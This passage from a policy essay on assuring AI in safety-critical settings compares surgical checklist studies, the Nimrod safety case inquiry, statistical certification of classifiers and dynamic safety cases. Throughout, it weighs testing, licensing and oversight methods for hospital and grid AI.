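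*Change control* works well when the developer owns the whole product, and the FDA's predetermined change control plans already provide a version of it. For a product built on someone else's language model, the buyer needs a contract that fixes the version, requires notice of any change and lets the buyer return to the old version. Someone also has to keep a set of test cases that the developer has never seen. A large hospital group can afford its own set, but small hospitals would have to share one. The model's supplier would have to keep old versions running and would probably pass on the cost.

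*Operator licensing* is the hardest to transfer. A US nuclear company needs a licence, and so does each person who operates a reactor's controls. Operators have to keep passing tests, partly in a simulator. A similar rule for hospitals would let them use high-risk AI only after showing that they could test it, monitor it and manage without it. Many small hospitals would fail, and predictive AI is already much less common in independent hospitals than in those that belong to larger systems. Regulators could accept a shared testing service in place of in-house experts, but independent hospitals and small utilities would probably need public money to use one. Individual licensing makes more sense in grid control rooms, which already employ certified operators and have simulators. The grid company would pay for tests in which the AI gives bad advice and pass the cost on to customers through their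 bills.

### The surgical checklist

Surgery has already borrowed the checklist from aviation, with mixed results. Pilots have used checklists since the 1930s. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for operating theatres. The team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

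Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) tested the surgical safety checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing about 3,700 patients treated before its introduction with about 4,000 treated after. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. Many health systems then made the checklist compulsory.

Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 Ontario hospitals that adopted a surgical safety checklist, comparing more than 100,000 operations from the three months before adoption with a similar number from the three months after. The adjusted death rate was 0.71 percent before and 0.65 percent after, a difference that could be due to chance. The complication rate hardly changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 percent.

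Statistical uncertainty explains some of the gap between the studies. Ontario's confidence interval ran from 20 percent lower odds of death to 3 percent higher. That excludes the near-halving of deaths found in 2009, but a 20 percent reduction would have saved about 150 lives in three months. Ontario's hospitals also started with fewer deaths, so there were fewer to prevent. The 2009 study had no comparison group, and its hospitals had volunteered, so other improvements and the staff's awareness of being studied may account for part of its result.

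The other explanation is that staff in Ontario's hospitals filled in the checklist without doing the checks properly. The eight hospitals in the first study had local leaders who introduced the checklist and trained the teams. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used it, and they reported almost perfect compliance. But a hospital will record full compliance even if a nurse ticks every box while the surgeon is still washing. No one observed operations for the Ontario study, so it cannot show how often this happened.

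A later trial in two Norwegian hospitals supports the view that the checklist's effect depends on how it is introduced. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it one surgical specialty at a time, in random order, and trained the staff. The complication rate fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent.

Airlines combine checklists with repeated simulator training and with checks on how crews use them. A hospital that copies only the paperwork leaves out the training and the checks. The same could happen with AI oversight. If a regulator counts signed forms confirming that a clinician reviewed the AI's output, it will probably find that nearly all reviews have one. Counting how many planted errors clinicians catch would cost more, but it would measure their ability to catch mistakes, which is what protects patients.

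### Objections

Safety cases can have the same problem on a larger scale, because the people who write them usually want the system to pass. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case that should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's public inquiry reported in 2009 that the company had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, without making this clear to the Ministry of Defence. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. The inquiry also criticised the project's independent adviser, QinetiQ, for endorsing work it had not properly checked.

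Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, writing them with the people who operate the equipment, and calling them "risk cases" to change what authors looked for. Another remedy is to set the pass criteria before anyone sees the results. Tan did this when testing AI in the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. The calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough did not meet the rule set in advance, so the result went to an engineer for judgement instead of passing. This was a small demonstration by the framework's own author, but the rule would be easy to copy.

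Fixed pass marks do not help if the reviewer depends on the company for future work. Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial ties, new ways of paying auditors, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Their proposals concern companies that build the most advanced AI, but a hospital's safety reviewer could face the same conflict of interest.

Cost is a fair objection to applying every method to every tool. A program that predicts missed appointments does not need a safety case. Grading tools by risk lets a small developer sell low-risk tools without the burden that aviation places on flight controls. When the developer of a high-risk tool saves money by skipping tests, patients and customers bear the consequences later through injuries and blackouts.

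The hardest objection to answer is that delay can lead to deaths. Littlewood and Strigini themselves observe that human surgeons fail fairly often, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk. Suppose 500 hospitals are waiting for a sepsis tool that would prevent two deaths a year in each of them if it works. If it does, a year of extra testing would result in 1,000 deaths that the tool could have prevented. But suppose there is only a one in four chance that it works, and that otherwise its false alarms distract staff and cause one extra death a year in each hospital. Releasing it immediately would then prevent an expected 250 deaths over that year and cause an expected 375.

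If the chance of success were one in two, immediate release would prevent more deaths than it caused in the first year. The argument therefore depends on how good the early evidence is, and that evidence is weak for most clinical models. A staged release would avoid much of the dilemma by letting a random half of hospitals start at once while the other half waited. This would halve the average delay and show whether the tool saves lives.

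### The National Academies' conclusions

The National Academies committee wants regulators to act instead of waiting for accidents. It says manufacturers should show that a system is safe enough before it comes into broad use, and groups that want to deploy machine learning in safety-critical systems should submit their plans to a body like the boards that review research on human subjects. The committee found that current government guidance alone cannot meet the strict requirements of such systems. It also found that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, which they will have to reconcile.

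The proposal would fit hospitals best because they already have research review boards, while few water utilities have anything similar. However, a board reviews a plan, and practice can depart far from the plan, as the Ontario checklist shows. Proof before use is realistic for a claim such as "misses fewer than one case in ten", but under the 3/n bound, testing cannot prove claims about very rare failures.

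An error rate of 5 percent is excellent on a standard image-recognition test, but the most critical industrial systems may have to fail less than once in a billion times. The committee considers this gap essentially impossible to close by learning from data alone. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, since one misread image need not cause the whole system to fail. The airport sign alert, for example, gets 12 chances to see each sign. The committee concludes that engineers must assume the AI will often be uncertain or wrong when they design the rest of the system, and this conclusion does not depend on the exact size of the gap.

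### Statistical certification

Levy and Perl (2026) are more optimistic about measurement. In *Bounding the Black Box*, they propose a certificate that a regulator could issue without seeing inside a model. For an image classifier, it would work as follows:

1. The regulator publishes the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions to cover, such as glare or a scratched lens.
2. The developer takes images that the model classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies of each.
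3. For every copy, the developer records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
4. If those values follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation, the developer uses its curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. The developer averages the estimates over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The model passes if the total is below the published rate.

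The first step is the most useful because it makes a public body state how much risk is acceptable, which the EU AI Act does not do, and separates that choice from the measurement. The certificate would apply only to the stated conditions, and any material update would require a new one.

The measurement is less convincing at the failure rate in Levy and Perl's example, an automatic braking system allowed to fail once in a billion hours. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which also gives the simple bound on an aviation network's error rate. At 99 percent confidence, a margin of one percentage point requires about 23,000 images, which is feasible, but a margin of one in a billion requires about 2 × 10¹⁸. Processing them at a thousand a second would take more than 70 million years. Levy and Perl say developers can calculate the required number of images in advance, but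 they do not give it for this example. Their case study also reports no measured failure rate.

Using a normal curve does not avoid the problem, because it estimates very rare events from common ones, and a small error in the curve's shape can make the estimate for rare events badly wrong. In tests against exact answers, the method was off by less than 1 percent for small aviation networks and by up to 0.17 percentage points for a language model. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough to support a claim of one failure in 100, but it is more than a million times larger than a failure rate of one in a billion.

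Testing only images that the model first classified correctly creates another gap. Suppose a braking system fails to recognise 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in clear conditions. The developer would test only the other 950, and if glare and scratches never changed those answers, the model would pass despite missing one pedestrian in 20. A regulator would also have to require an ordinary accuracy test. With that addition and a modest target, the method could suit a model that reads medical scans.

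### Safety cases for changing AI

Lee and colleagues accept that AI breaks the assumptions of a traditional safety case, because developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training it, and its behaviour depends on the instructions and tools around it. They draw on a review of 112 studies to offer templates that link each claim to an argument and evidence, and they want the case to change as test results and monitoring data arrive. They also propose software to help developers build the case, a validator that government bodies or accredited reviewers would use to check it, and a registry to keep approved versions.

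A safety case that updates itself depends on the quality of the data it receives. A rise in false alarms would show up quickly, but missed diagnoses might not appear unless the hospital looked for them. A validator that checks whether every claim has evidence could also approve a consistent argument that left out an important hazard.

Some of the templates argue that a new system is no riskier than the one it replaces. This argument is useful where no agreed standard exists, but it requires measurements of the old system. A hospital that does not know how many sepsis cases its doctors missed before it introduced an AI cannot show that the AI is no worse. Lee and colleagues tried their approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, where a mistake can waste money but is unlikely to injure anyone, so its value in a hospital ward or a control room is untested.
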